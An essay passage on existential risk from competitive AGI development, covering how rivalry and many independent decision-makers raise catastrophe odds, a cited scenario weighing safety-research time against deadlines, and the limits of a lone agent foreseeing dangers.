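Competition makes it harder to take the steps carefully. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology. Having more decision-makers also creates more chances for a mistake, even if none of them is racing. Suppose a step would kill everyone, and each agent has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. A single agent would take the step 5% of the time, but if ten agents judged independently, at least one would take it about 40% of the time. For accidents that do only local damage, having many agents may be safer, because they can learn from one another's failures.

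A single agent with no rivals could also take as long as it needed. In Gan's scenario, fear of being overtaken by a rival limits a company's whole project to 30 months. The final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times, which takes at least 17 months even with all the company's computing power. If the research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, it needs more than 34 months, and the company has to break either the safety limit or the deadline.

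One of Gan's plans is to do the safety research first and then repeat the original course of development. Because computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can repeat that course with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research and for customers. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures rest on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. They also assume that lessons from today's models will still apply to stronger ones, which is doubtful on the relocation view.

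So a lone agent would need to know roughly how much it could learn by waiting. It would also need to know which inventions are protective and which are dangerous, so that it could develop the protective ones first, as Bostrom recommends. It would have to suspect dangers like the magnesium fire before it had any examples of them. Having no rivals would give it time to look for these dangers, but wouldn't help it work out where to look, and nobody else could notice a gap in its model of the world.

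A single agent could also decide to stop taking unprecedented actions, which would make their number finite. This would be much easier for one agent than for many, who would all have to stop together. But the agent would still face state risks for as long as it existed. To have a 99% chance of surviving the next million years, it would need to keep those risks below a total of about one in 100 million per year, and no civilisation has a record long enough to check such a figure.
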